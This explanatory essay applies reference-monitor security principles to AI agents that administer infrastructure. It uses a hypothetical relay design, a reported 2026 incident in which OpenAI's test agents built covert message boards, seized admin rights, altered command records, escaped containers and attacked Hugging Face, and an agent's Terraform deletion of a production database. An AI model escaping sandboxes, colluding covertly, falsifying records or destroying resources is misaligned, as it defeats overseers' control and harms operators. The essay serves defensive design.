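# Where to put the reference monitor when AI agents administer the infrastructure

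## The three requirements of a reference monitor, and what an agent with administrator rights does to them

A reference monitor is the part of a computer system that checks every attempt by a user or program to use a resource, such as a file, a device or another program, and allows the attempt only if a policy permits it. The idea dates from work for the United States Air Force in the early 1970s. A monitor is useful only if every access passes through it, the users and programs it constrains cannot change it, and it is simple enough for people to verify that it works.

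AI agents make all three requirements harder to meet. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, and some organisations now give agents the work of a system administrator. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists infrastructure changes and software deployments among the actions that agents increasingly propose, alongside payments and the control of physical devices. An administering agent is one with rights to change networks, servers, deployments or permissions. Its ordinary work changes the infrastructure that the monitor is part of. Whether the monitor survives those changes depends largely on where its designers put it and who can write to it.

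### The 1972 design

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of an Air Force panel on a problem that time-sharing had created. Programs and data belonging to people with different security clearances now sat in one machine's memory at the same time, and many of those people wrote their own programs. The panel wanted a machine that would stay secure even when a legitimate user deliberately tried to take it over.

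In the summary volume of the study, Anderson defines a subject as anything that can access the system's resources, such as a user or a program, and an object as anything a subject can access, including data, programs, devices and memory. A subject can also be an object, since one program may be able to stop another. The access rules fit in a matrix with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted kinds of access (read, write, execute and so on) in each cell. The monitor checks each attempted access against the matrix and refuses any that it does not permit. Strictly, "reference monitor" is the name of the concept and "reference validation mechanism" is the name of the hardware and software that implement it, but "reference monitor" is now usually used for both.

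The authorizations must be stored somewhere, and somebody must be able to change them. Anderson counts both the stored authorizations and the programs that maintain them among the security-sensitive parts of the system. He expected authorizations to change frequently, so he expected those programs to be inside the "security kernel", the small protected core that also holds the monitor. Anderson gave this point one sentence in 1972, but it becomes the hard part when agents administer the infrastructure.

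The study sets three requirements. The mechanism must be tamperproof, every access must invoke it, and it must be small enough for analysis and testing to show that it is correct. Each requirement guards against a different failure, which is easiest to see by dropping one and keeping the other two.

A monitor that is small, well tested and present on every path can still fail if a user alters it. Anderson describes attackers who add to the operating system, or temporarily replace parts of it, to give their own programs wider access, and others who target the file that lists the authorized users. After such a change, every access still passes through the monitor, but the monitor permits accesses it should deny.

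Even a tamperproof, verifiable monitor cannot control accesses that bypass it. In 1972 these were usually the operating system's own accesses. Most machines applied memory protection only to user programs and suspended it for the operating system, which needed to reach all of memory. In most systems a service routine also could not identify the program that had called it. A user who could not read a piece of memory directly could therefore try to make the operating system read it for him. Anderson concludes that if a system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also be tamperproof and small enough to verify.

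If only verifiability is missing, the monitor may be sound, or it may contain a design error or a trap door left by one of its builders, and nobody can tell which. The operating systems of the time were hard to verify because they ran to 100,000 instructions or more. Hiring a team to break in can reveal flaws, but a failed attempt doesn't prove there are none, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. Flaws also stay hidden in daily use because people doing normal work don't try improper paths.

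One commercial system missed all three requirements. The Honeywell HIS 635 had a register that confined each user program to its own area of memory, but its operating system, GCOS III, mostly ran with that check suspended, even when it did input and output for a user, so the check was not always in force. If GCOS III itself is counted as the monitor, then, as Anderson points out, the monitor contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and nobody could test it completely. On tampering, he refers to the break-ins that had already succeeded.

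### Complete mediation, and how much one has to trust

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the second requirement complete mediation, the name it still has: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the check has to cover initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also wrote that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then.

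An administering agent mostly does maintenance, so a check that covers only normal operation misses most of its work. When several agents share one credential, it is harder to identify which one is acting. Wu and colleagues describe a problem with remembered answers that is specific to agents. An agent may revise an action after someone has approved it, so the approval applies to an earlier version than the one that runs.

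The trusted computing base is all the hardware, software and configuration that must work correctly for the policy to hold. "Trusted" here means that the policy depends on these parts, whether or not anyone has good grounds for trusting them. The base always includes the monitor and usually much more, and it can include tools outside the running system. Anderson wanted the compilers and linkers that produce security software to be free of trap doors, or else to have output that someone could check independently. By that standard, an agent that builds the monitor's software belongs to the trusted computing base, whatever permissions it has once the monitor is running.

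Saltzer and Schroeder use a small example to show how the base grows. A processor register holds two numbers, the lowest memory address that the running program may use and how many locations beyond it the program may use. Hardware checks every memory reference against those numbers. The check would be worthless if any program could load new numbers into the register, so a second mechanism permits loading only while the privileged state bit is on. A user program can turn that bit on only through an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor program at a planned entry point. The supervisor keeps a table of the numbers for each user's share of the machine, and that table must be where user programs cannot reach it. To rely on one comparison, the designer therefore has to guard the comparison, the numbers, the right to change the numbers, and the table they come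 from.

The same paper states the general problem as whether a user called O'Hara has any way to access file X. Answering this requires checking the permissions on X, then whether O'Hara may change those permissions, then whether O'Hara may change the list of people who may change them, and so on upwards. Unless this sequence ends at an authority that O'Hara cannot influence, the permissions on X give very little protection. A control path is a chain of permitted steps by which an identity can change something it has no direct right to change. In a large system, people have to compute these paths because they cannot see them by reading the permissions one at a time.

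### A build agent, an audit agent and a relay

Suppose a company runs two agents. The build agent administers the infrastructure by creating servers, configuring the network, deploying software and adjusting permissions. The audit agent checks the build agent's work and reports problems to people. The audit agent will need to ask why some changes were necessary, but private instructions from the build agent could compromise the audit. The company therefore allows the agents to exchange messages only through a relay, a small service that forwards each message and writes a copy to a log that people read.

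That rule is a communication policy, which defines which agents may exchange messages or data and through which channels. An access matrix for messages to the audit agent might look like this.

| Subject | Relay | Relay's rules | Audit agent's inbox | Network settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build agent | send | no access | no access | read, write |
| Audit agent | send | read | read | read |
| Relay | – | read | write | no access |

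According to the matrix, the build agent can send to the relay but cannot change the relay's rules or write to the inbox. However, it can also write the network settings, so it may be able to open a route to the audit agent that bypasses the relay, or send the traffic to a different relay that keeps no log. The matrix forbids neither, because writing network settings is the build agent's job.

Communication is also harder to confine than file access. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that every mechanism shared between users is a potential information path between them. Two agents on one infrastructure share storage, build logs, server names, and perhaps a package service like the one OpenAI's agents used as a message board. If the build agent can write somewhere that the audit agent can read, they have a channel, even if nobody intended one.

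In this example one such channel is unavoidable, because the audit agent has to read the build agent's output, and that output can carry a message. The company can route the output through a point that records it and can limit its form, but it cannot close the channel and still have an audit. Complete mediation for communication therefore means finding every place where one agent writes and the other reads, and the official message service is only one of many.

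### The enforcement point, the decision and the policy store

"The gateway" or "the policy engine" usually has three parts, though people often talk about it as a single thing to protect. The enforcement point lets a request through or stops it. A deciding component compares the request with the rules and returns an answer. The policy store holds the rules and is where people change them. XACML, an access-control standard that Wu and colleagues discuss, has separate points for administration, decision and enforcement. NIST, the American standards body, makes a similar split in its network guidance, according to CyberDefenders' *Zero Trust Architecture*, a company glossary: one component decides, another opens or closes the connection, and the two communicate over a channel separate from the application traffic.

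In the example, the relay is the enforcement point. Suppose it queries a separate decision service, and the rules are stored in a file in a code repository.

Suppose the company locks down the relay so that the build agent can neither modify nor replace it. If the build agent can still redeploy the decision service, it can install a version that approves everything, and the relay will forward whatever arrives. If the company locks down the decision service too, but leaves the build agent with write access to the repository that holds the rules, the agent can edit the policy to permit a forbidden message. This is probably the hardest case to detect, because the relay and the decision service both still work correctly and a test of the software would pass.

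Guarding the rules file with signatures and reviews does not protect a company if the build agent can replace the relay with a program that never consults the rules, or can route traffic around it. The relay's settings for finding and recognising the decision service also need protection, even though they do not look like policy, because anyone who can change them can control the decisions the relay receives. The log needs the same care because, as Saltzer and Schroeder note, a clever attacker can undo internally stored records of tampering.

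Even good work on the deciding component alone leaves these gaps open. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, propose a standard for the step at which an agent's proposed action receives the authority to run. Under it, a decision to allow an action can support a single-use grant for that exact action. In each of 100 trials of a small implementation for financial transfers, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. That is decent evidence that the grant logic works, at least for a store held in one computer's memory. They state that a decision to allow does not establish complete mediation, which depends on the deployment, and in particular on there being no other way to produce the same effect. Leaving that to the people who deploy the standard is reasonable for most agents, but an administering agent can edit the deployment.

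### When the subject is also the administrator

The classical monitor was designed on the assumption that ordinary subjects could not reconfigure the machine, which was close to the definition of an ordinary subject. An attacker who gained supervisory control had defeated the system, and the 1972 design existed to prevent that. Some people did hold that control, but they were not among the users the monitor was meant to contain, and the authorizations came from what Anderson calls an external authority.

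A company that deploys an administering agent gives it, from the first day, much of the access that Anderson's malicious user had to find a flaw to obtain. The agent can create network paths that did not exist when the designers listed the paths to check. It may have deployment rights over the server that runs the monitor. People can no longer finish verifying the trusted computing base, because each change the agent makes to it may invalidate what they have already established.

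The company might answer that the agent is part of the security apparatus, like a trusted administrator, which was also the defence of GCOS III. But if the agent can suspend the check, the 1972 rule requires the agent itself to be tamperproof and small enough to verify. An agent whose behaviour changes with the text it reads is hard to call tamperproof, and a large language model, with its billions of numerical parameters, is even harder to verify than 300,000 instructions were.

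Human administrators have always had this power, and organisations have lived with it. But the Air Force study required the people who built and maintained its systems to be cleared and highly reliable, and it is unclear what a comparable background check for a language model would consist of. Organisations can also limit human administrators by dividing the work between them, and they can divide an agent's rights in the same way. A build agent can manage a hundred application servers without any rights over the relay, its rules or the network that leads to it. Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys, fits changes to those. The open question is whether the divided rights stay separate in practice once someone traces the control paths between them.

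Any system in which an agent administers the infrastructure raises three questions. Which paths reach the protected object without passing the check? Who can change the check, the component that decides, or the rules, either directly or through a control path? How much hardware, software and configuration has to work correctly for the first two answers to be true? The third question matters because one can often produce reassuring answers to the first two by trusting a very large platform without saying so.

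These questions are not about what the agent wants, and it could break the communication policy for at least three reasons. It could make a mistake, such as deleting a network rule that looks unused or forgetting to close a connection it opened while debugging. It could be hijacked by text it reads while working, such as a web page or a comment in a source file, if it follows instructions in that text as though they came from its operator. Or it could be pursuing an aim of its own that its developers did not intend and that the relay obstructs. People disagree a good deal about how likely the third is.

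The placement of the enforcement point should not depend on who is right. All three kinds of agent can end up making the same change to the same rules file, and putting the file out of reach stops all of them. Anderson likewise preferred the term "malicious user" because it avoided futile arguments about motive. The panel did not need to distinguish a foreign agent from a disgruntled employee. The Air Force's requirements included safeguards against programs that disabled security controls, whether accidentally or deliberately.

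The cause does affect how hard the agent will look for a gap. A mistaken agent finds one by accident, while a hijacked agent or one with its own aim may search, trying the package service, the build logs and the server names in turn. A design therefore has to assume that the agent will search. The cause also matters for messages that the policy permits. The 1972 study warned that an untrustworthy processor in a network could collect classified data from other processors by making apparently legitimate requests. Similarly, the build agent can send the audit agent a misleading explanation, or text that hijacks it, through the relay without breaking the rules. The monitor will forward the message, so the company has to rely on the log and whoever reads it.

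## The package service that OpenAI's agents used as a message board

OpenAI intended to prohibit most of the agents it was training and testing in the spring and summer of 2026 from contacting each other. Some of them did so anyway from May until July, with a gap of a few days, through a service that OpenAI had given them for installing software. By the end, agents had administrator access to part of the company's research infrastructure, and several hundred had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

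OpenAI had given these agents tasks inside closed environments and no rights over the surrounding infrastructure. They had to gain step by step the rights that an administering agent starts with, so the case shows which missing protection each step relied on.

### The closed container and the service beside it

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report describes the intended design. Each run of an agent had its own container, an isolated environment with a command shell, a programming language and any other tools the task needed. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, so an agent with full use of its container still had only the outside access its configuration allowed. Some workloads were to have no internet access, while others could browse through a web cache, a service that fetched pages under central rules.

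Agents often need to install software from public registries on the internet. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, inside the research environment. Containers requested packages from Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could fetch them, and it kept copies. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential.

This arrangement is sensible in principle, since one service connects to the outside in place of thousands of containers. It gave OpenAI two enforcement points for outside access: the network boundary, which blocked direct connections, and Artifactory, which controlled what it fetched for containers. It provided none for messages between agents. OpenAI names uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into a model's network activity as the risks for these controls. It does not mention contact between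 containers, presumably because no network connection joined them.

### From a note in May to a cluster in July

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory on April 20. On May 12, an agent that could not reach a protein database file it needed left the first note to other agents, requesting the file in case one of them had it. By the next day, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. The agents used the credential OpenAI had issued, for operations the credential permitted, and exploited no flaw.

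The later steps did involve flaws. On May 26 agents made Artifactory send requests to outside internet addresses for them, partly by using information from the message board. On June 26 agents used a fault in how Artifactory issued credentials to make themselves its administrators. They created accounts that would outlast their runs and installed extensions that executed their commands inside the service.

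OpenAI had several chances to notice what the agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Heavy agent traffic then made Artifactory unavailable late on July 4, and the people who investigated on July 5 found the unauthorised accounts and extensions. Other OpenAI responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the leaders of the July 5 response did not know about it or understand what the contact between agents meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of the technical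 report.

The July 5 team saw a compromised server and dealt with that. It revoked credentials, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable routes and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. According to the technical report, a rebuilt Artifactory came online on July 6, though the summary lists the rebuild under July 8. The rebuild erased the message board as a side effect.

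Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came up. By that afternoon they had a new message board. This time they wrote their messages into the names of directories, which they could create without logging in.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. Agents found login credentials exposed on the public internet, shared them on the board, and used them in combination with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. On July 13 agents also stole the key that Artifactory used to sign its credentials, which let them forge administrator credentials whenever they needed them. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found that key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read, and used it to regain administrator access.

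July 19 was the worst day for OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They broke out of an Artifactory container onto the machine running it and became administrators of that machine's research cluster (a group of machines managed as one). They also created public load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and may have exposed some internal systems. The agents read the secrets and took over the machine after a monitoring alert at 12:03 UTC and before responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

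Most of this effort went into passing a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a piece of software through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. Agents with impossible tasks and very large budgets kept looking for other ways to score. That supports the design assumption that an agent will search for gaps, even when nobody has hijacked it and its only aim is to finish its assignment.

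The messages also changed what agents did. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had received permission. Some agents refused to take part at all. But if an agent can take a stranger's message as an instruction, a communication policy helps prevent unauthorised actions as well as leaked secrets.

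### How much contact there was, and how well anyone knows

The best counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations. About 1,200 of them used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it.

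The board probably did turn ordinary agents into attackers to some extent, as the "GO" message suggests. However, the agents that found the board were mostly the ones with impossible tasks, which were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 90% figure is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do after reading the same messages.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, so they could not examine the first message boards in May or the takeover on July 19. Virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigators' assignment did not include judging the safeguards or the planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that nothing important was withheld beyond what the report marks.

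The investigators could not read that much text themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators say they cannot rule out deception in its analysis. Deception would affect the headline counts less than the descriptions of what agents were trying to do, because counting cache entries is fairly mechanical. If anything, the message count is low, since agents also passed information through other parts of Artifactory and through outside services.

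The reliability of the records bears more directly on enforcement. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent at least once made the record show a different command from the one that ran. The cases that METR found were small, obvious tests. The message board, which was the main record of what the agents said to each other, was stored where the agents could write. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster that ran Artifactory. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed its contents but cannot rule it out.

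### Where the design fell short of a reference monitor

Complete mediation failed because OpenAI treated writing to Artifactory as package management. In an access matrix, every agent would have read access and some form of write access to the service. Each permission looks harmless on its own, but together they let any agent send a message to any other. No component checked whether agent A was allowed to pass information to agent B, so none could block the message. The shared credential made this worse, because a service that receives the same login from many agents cannot enforce a rule about pairs of agents.

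The tamperproof requirement failed on June 26, if not earlier. Artifactory stood between the containers and the internet, and from that day agents could create accounts on it and run their own code in it, so it could no longer restrain them. On July 19 the requirement also failed at the network level, when agents used stolen credentials to change the network itself.

Whoever controls a package service can also affect more than the network, because machines install and run the software it supplies. From July 9, agents tried to exploit this by planting their own software in Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted program image, so that a machine requesting the trusted image would receive theirs. The substitution in the cache worked. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine fetched or ran the planted image, but that was luck, because no check prevented it.

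As for verifiability, the sandbox only needed something that could hand a known package to a container. OpenAI used a general-purpose commercial product that handles many package formats, runs plug-ins, issues its own credentials and fetches material from other servers. All of that code joined the trusted computing base when OpenAI made the containers depend on it. OpenAI says that it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents still found several previously unknown flaws. Anderson's warning that a failed break-in proves little applies almost unchanged, though the attackers here were the agents being tested.

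OpenAI attributes much of what happened to those unknown flaws, and to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. This reasonably explains the internet access and the takeover, which a flawless Artifactory would have prevented, but not the message board. The May board needed no flaw and, as METR understands it, the permissions needed to install packages were enough for the main July board too. The repair of July 5 and 6 came close to testing this. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew of but left a store that all the agents could alter and read, and the board was back in under three days.

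### Why a shared store is a channel

Butler Lampson described the general problem in his 1973 paper *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. He imagines a customer who gives private data to a service program, such as one that calculates taxes, and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson calls preventing such leaks confinement. He lists ways the program could leak the data. It could write to a file that the owner can read, send the owner a message, or hide information in the customer's bill, if the owner sees the bill.

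In Lampson's most instructive example, a service program sends data to its owner without write permission. Suppose the system does not let one program write to a file while another has it open for reading. The service program opens the file for reading to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, while the owner repeatedly tries to write to the file and notes whether each attempt succeeds. This lets the program send as many bits as it has time for. Lampson uses the term covert channels for channels that nobody intended to carry information at all, such as a program's effect on how busy the machine is.

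Agent A can send agent B a message through any store if A can choose between actions that leave the store in different states, and B can do something whose result depends on that state. If B can tell *n* states apart, each use of the store carries up to log₂ *n* bits. This is true whatever the designers intended the store for, and whether the information is in a file's contents or its name.

A directory name of 100 characters, using 26 letters, ten digits and the underscore, has 37¹⁰⁰ possible values and so carries up to about 520 bits, enough for a sentence. Agents sent longer messages by using more names. METR found about 6,000 whole files on the board, which agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces and stored as separate entries.

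Lampson's two programs have the same owner, who can arrange a code beforehand. The agents had arranged no code, and the first one to leave a note did not know whether anyone would read it. Still, METR observed agents understanding messages that seemed to contain too little context, and suggests that this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. A designer probably can't rely on two isolated agents having no common code.

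Lampson also gives a rule that would have shown the problem with this design. If a confined program calls another program, the second program must either be trusted not to leak or be confined as well. OpenAI confined the containers but let them call Artifactory, which was not confined, since it could reach the internet and kept material from one caller where the next could find it. The whole policy therefore depended on trusting Artifactory to keep outside requests within bounds and to isolate its users from one another. According to METR, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to isolate users.

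### What a read-only mirror would have closed

The obvious fix is to give agents a package mirror they cannot write to. How much this would have helped depends on whether all agents share the mirror and whether it fetches new packages on request. The table compares an ordinary shared mirror, which fetches packages on request and caches them, with a separate mirror for each agent, which holds a fixed set of packages and has no outside connection.

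| Route | Shared mirror, read-only, fetches on request | Separate mirror for each agent, read-only, fixed contents |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in files, labels or directory names | closed | closed |
| Requests for invented names, which the cache then records | open | closed |
| Internet access through the package service | open if the agent can influence what the mirror fetches | closed |
| Takeover of the service through a software flaw | affects every agent | affects one agent's mirror, unless mirrors share a machine or a key |
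| Web cache and outside websites | open | open |
| Timing effects on shared hardware | open | open |

The invented names show why "read-only" is an imprecise description. When an agent asks a caching service for something new, the service records the request, so reading from the store changes it. The first message board in the July evaluations worked this way. Agents requested discussion pages with made-up names, the names stayed in the cache, and other agents read them there. The board could have existed even if a company had removed every write permission. It was active about five hours before the main one.

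A takeover is harder to contain. An agent that broke into its own separate mirror would find neither other agents' messages nor a route to the internet, so it would gain little unless it could also escape the mirror's container. On July 19, agents did get from an Artifactory container to the machine running it. If one machine hosts a hundred mirrors, they are only as well separated as the containers on that machine.

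Tens of thousands of separate mirrors would also be expensive. One fixed collection that all agents read, served by a program that keeps no record agents can see, would cost less and provide most of the benefit. If nothing an agent does can alter what another agent reads, timing is the only remaining channel. Somebody still has to add packages, and the choice of packages has to come from outside the evaluation. If a person or a program adds whatever agents request, agents can slowly pass messages through the list of packages.

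None of this would have affected the agents that could legitimately use the web cache. In May, agents in an unrelated workload used it to write to Hugging Face with exposed credentials and set up a small relay there for further requests. Any public website where one agent can post and another can read is also a shared store.

The remedy also doesn't carry over well to an agent that administers infrastructure. An evaluation agent can work with a fixed set of packages, but an agent that deploys software has to publish packages for other machines and agents to read, and the mirror removes its permission to publish.

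### What OpenAI changed, and what has happened since

Early on July 20, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI blocked the research containers' access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment.

The lasting changes that OpenAI announced in August cover the network, execution and monitoring. Network gateways and separate firewalls now limit outbound traffic to approved destinations, and further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary. Those further controls closely match the requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof, and their success depends on who can edit them. High-risk code has to run in virtual machines, which isolate it from the host machine more strongly than containers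 do. The sandbox and the cluster each have a layer of network isolation, and each layer is supposed to hold even if the other fails. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can still reach.

OpenAI added a common monitoring baseline for identities, networks and the control plane (the interfaces that change how a system is configured). It also began monitoring the written reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in all training and evaluation that involves tools. The most severe alerts page a person at any hour, and responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

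The network boundary failed again in September. During training, a model exploited a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is a large improvement in detection since June, when the run continued after the alert, but the enforcement point still let the traffic through.

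Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in September and restarted it on October 1 without live internet access. Agents now train on stored web material, and only authorised agents may communicate. OpenAI also set its own agents to attack the new arrangement. They escaped from the virtual machines and found a way to communicate by manipulating data in a processor's cache and timing how long the data took to load. This is a covert channel in Lampson's sense, because the cache is meant to speed up the processor and was not designed to carry messages.

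OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed flaws in several virtual machine products. It responded to the agents' communication by adding checks for attempts to collaborate. This is reasonable, because agents that share a processor can create a timing channel unless the hardware and scheduling prevent it, and preventing it is expensive at scale. But part of the communication policy now depends on a monitor detecting violations, because no mechanism blocks them.

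OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concludes that sandboxing alone should not be relied on for highly capable models. It describes clusters cut off entirely from the internet and continuous tests in which OpenAI's strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. Testing for contact between agents is new, and it addresses the risk that OpenAI left out when it named the risks of the original design.

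It is less certain how far the monitors can be relied on for this. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the July incident against its expanded system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied the incident closely and used what it learned to make its monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. The September lapse is better evidence because nobody staged it. OpenAI reported both results about its own systems.

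## Agents that write infrastructure-as-code

Infrastructure-as-code means files that describe servers, networks and permissions, which a tool turns into real resources. A company that lets an agent write these files gives it an authorized way to change infrastructure, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break in first. A few edited lines can open a network route or delete a database.

AI agents already write a good deal of infrastructure-as-code. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code repository) that touched infrastructure files on GitHub. Requests with traces of an AI agent rose from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026, about 23% of that month's total. The true share is probably higher, because the study attributes agent work that leaves no trace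 to humans or conventional bots.

### From a file to a running server

More than four-fifths of those requests used Terraform, a HashiCorp tool. An engineer or an agent writes a configuration listing the resources that should exist. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* describes the steps that follow.

The command `terraform plan` compares the configuration with the real infrastructure and lists the changes that would make them match. Terraform uses its state file, a record of the resources it manages, to match each entry in the configuration to a real resource, such as a server. It then checks those resources through the provider's API, the interface through which programs create, change and delete things in a cloud such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). `terraform apply` makes the changes through the same API, after asking for confirmation unless the user has told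 it not to. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource recorded in the state file for the current working directory.

The Terraform state file belongs to the trusted computing base. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform needs to know the current state of resources to work out what to change. If the file is empty, Terraform plans to build everything again. If someone swaps in a different file, the same command acts on different resources.

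Terraform can also save a plan and later apply exactly that plan, even if the configuration has since changed. This is a good solution to the problem Wu and colleagues raised, that an agent may revise an action after someone has approved it. But it only helps if the company applies the saved plan, because `terraform apply` computes a new one by default.

A check can sit in four places along this path.

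| Place | What can stop a change there | Who can change the check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's session | Requests for permission, blocked commands | Whoever controls the machine the agent runs on, sometimes the agent itself |
| The repository and its pipeline | Human review, automated policy rules | Anyone who can merge changes to the rules or the pipeline file, and the pipeline's administrators |
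| The identity that applies the plan | The permissions on its credentials | Whoever manages permissions in the cloud account |
| The cloud provider | Limits on whole accounts, protection settings on single resources | The organization's central administrators for account limits; anyone with rights over the resource for its settings |

Every change has to go through the provider's API, whichever tool requests it, so only checks on the identity and at the provider can cover all changes. However, the API receives requests one at a time, while a pipeline has the whole plan and can check the changes together. This is a good reason to have checks in both places, though only those at the API can serve as the reference monitor.

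### How an agent deleted the DataTalks.Club database

On February 26, 2026, nothing at any of these places stopped an agent from deleting the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free courses on data and machine learning. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the sequence of events.

Grigorev was moving another website to AWS and had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run Terraform. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate, but he added it to the existing setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to create the entire infrastructure from scratch. He stopped the agent when he saw the long list of resources, but it had already created some of them.

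He then told the agent to identify the duplicates and delete only those, which it began to do through AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the nearly empty state file with the real one, and Grigorev didn't notice. When the agent had trouble deleting some duplicates, it proposed `terraform destroy` as the cleaner method, which seemed logical to him, so he let it run. The state file now listed the production system, so the command deleted the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers.

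The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and one table had 1,943,200 rows. Its automatic snapshots disappeared with it. Grigorev upgraded his support contract to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his AWS bill. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission requests. He had told it not to touch production and to show him a list before deleting anything. Nobody had hijacked the agent, and nothing in either account suggests that it had an aim of its own. It appears to have been tidying up, using a state file that had changed since Grigorev last thought about it. A saved plan would have given him the list he asked for, with the production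 database on it.

Fortune (2026) accurately identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but such mistakes are common. This one did so much damage because the agent's session had no permission prompts, the Terraform commands ran outside any pipeline, the credentials could delete production, and the database had no deletion protection.

Grigorev then added protections in several of these places.

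| Protection | Place | Could an agent with the same AWS rights undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may not run commands or write files; Grigorev reviews each plan and runs it himself | The agent's session | Not while the setting holds |
| A Terraform setting that forbids destroying the database | The repository | Yes, if it can edit the file |
| AWS's own deletion protection | The cloud provider | Yes, by switching it off first |
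| Versioned backup files, separate from the database and from Terraform | The cloud provider | Probably, in several deliberate steps |
| The state file in shared storage | None; this protects an input to the plan | Yes, by overwriting it |
| A separate Terraform project for the new site | None; this limits what one destroy command can reach | Yes, by running the command in both projects |

He also set up a nightly job that restores and tests the latest backup. It doesn't prevent failures, but it reveals a missing backup before anyone needs it.

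None of these protections limits the permissions of the identity that applies the plan. Grigorev told Rootly that he kept a single AWS account because separate ones would be too much overhead for one person, though he would use them if he had a team for each service. His choice is reasonable for guarding against accidents, since an agent that makes a mistake will usually stop at a locked database, but it is weaker against an agent that looks for a way around the lock. In the same interview, he recalls a post about someone who blocked a file-deletion command, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

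### A rule that rejects the build agent's plan

In the example of the build agent and the audit agent, suppose the build agent's servers are on the subnet 10.0.1.0/24, which contains the 256 addresses that begin with 10.0.1. The audit agent is at 10.0.2.10 and the relay is at 10.0.3.5. The audit agent's firewall (a "security group" in AWS) accepts connections only from the relay. The relay drops some messages, and while debugging the problem, the build agent proposes a firewall rule that would let its own subnet connect directly to the audit agent.

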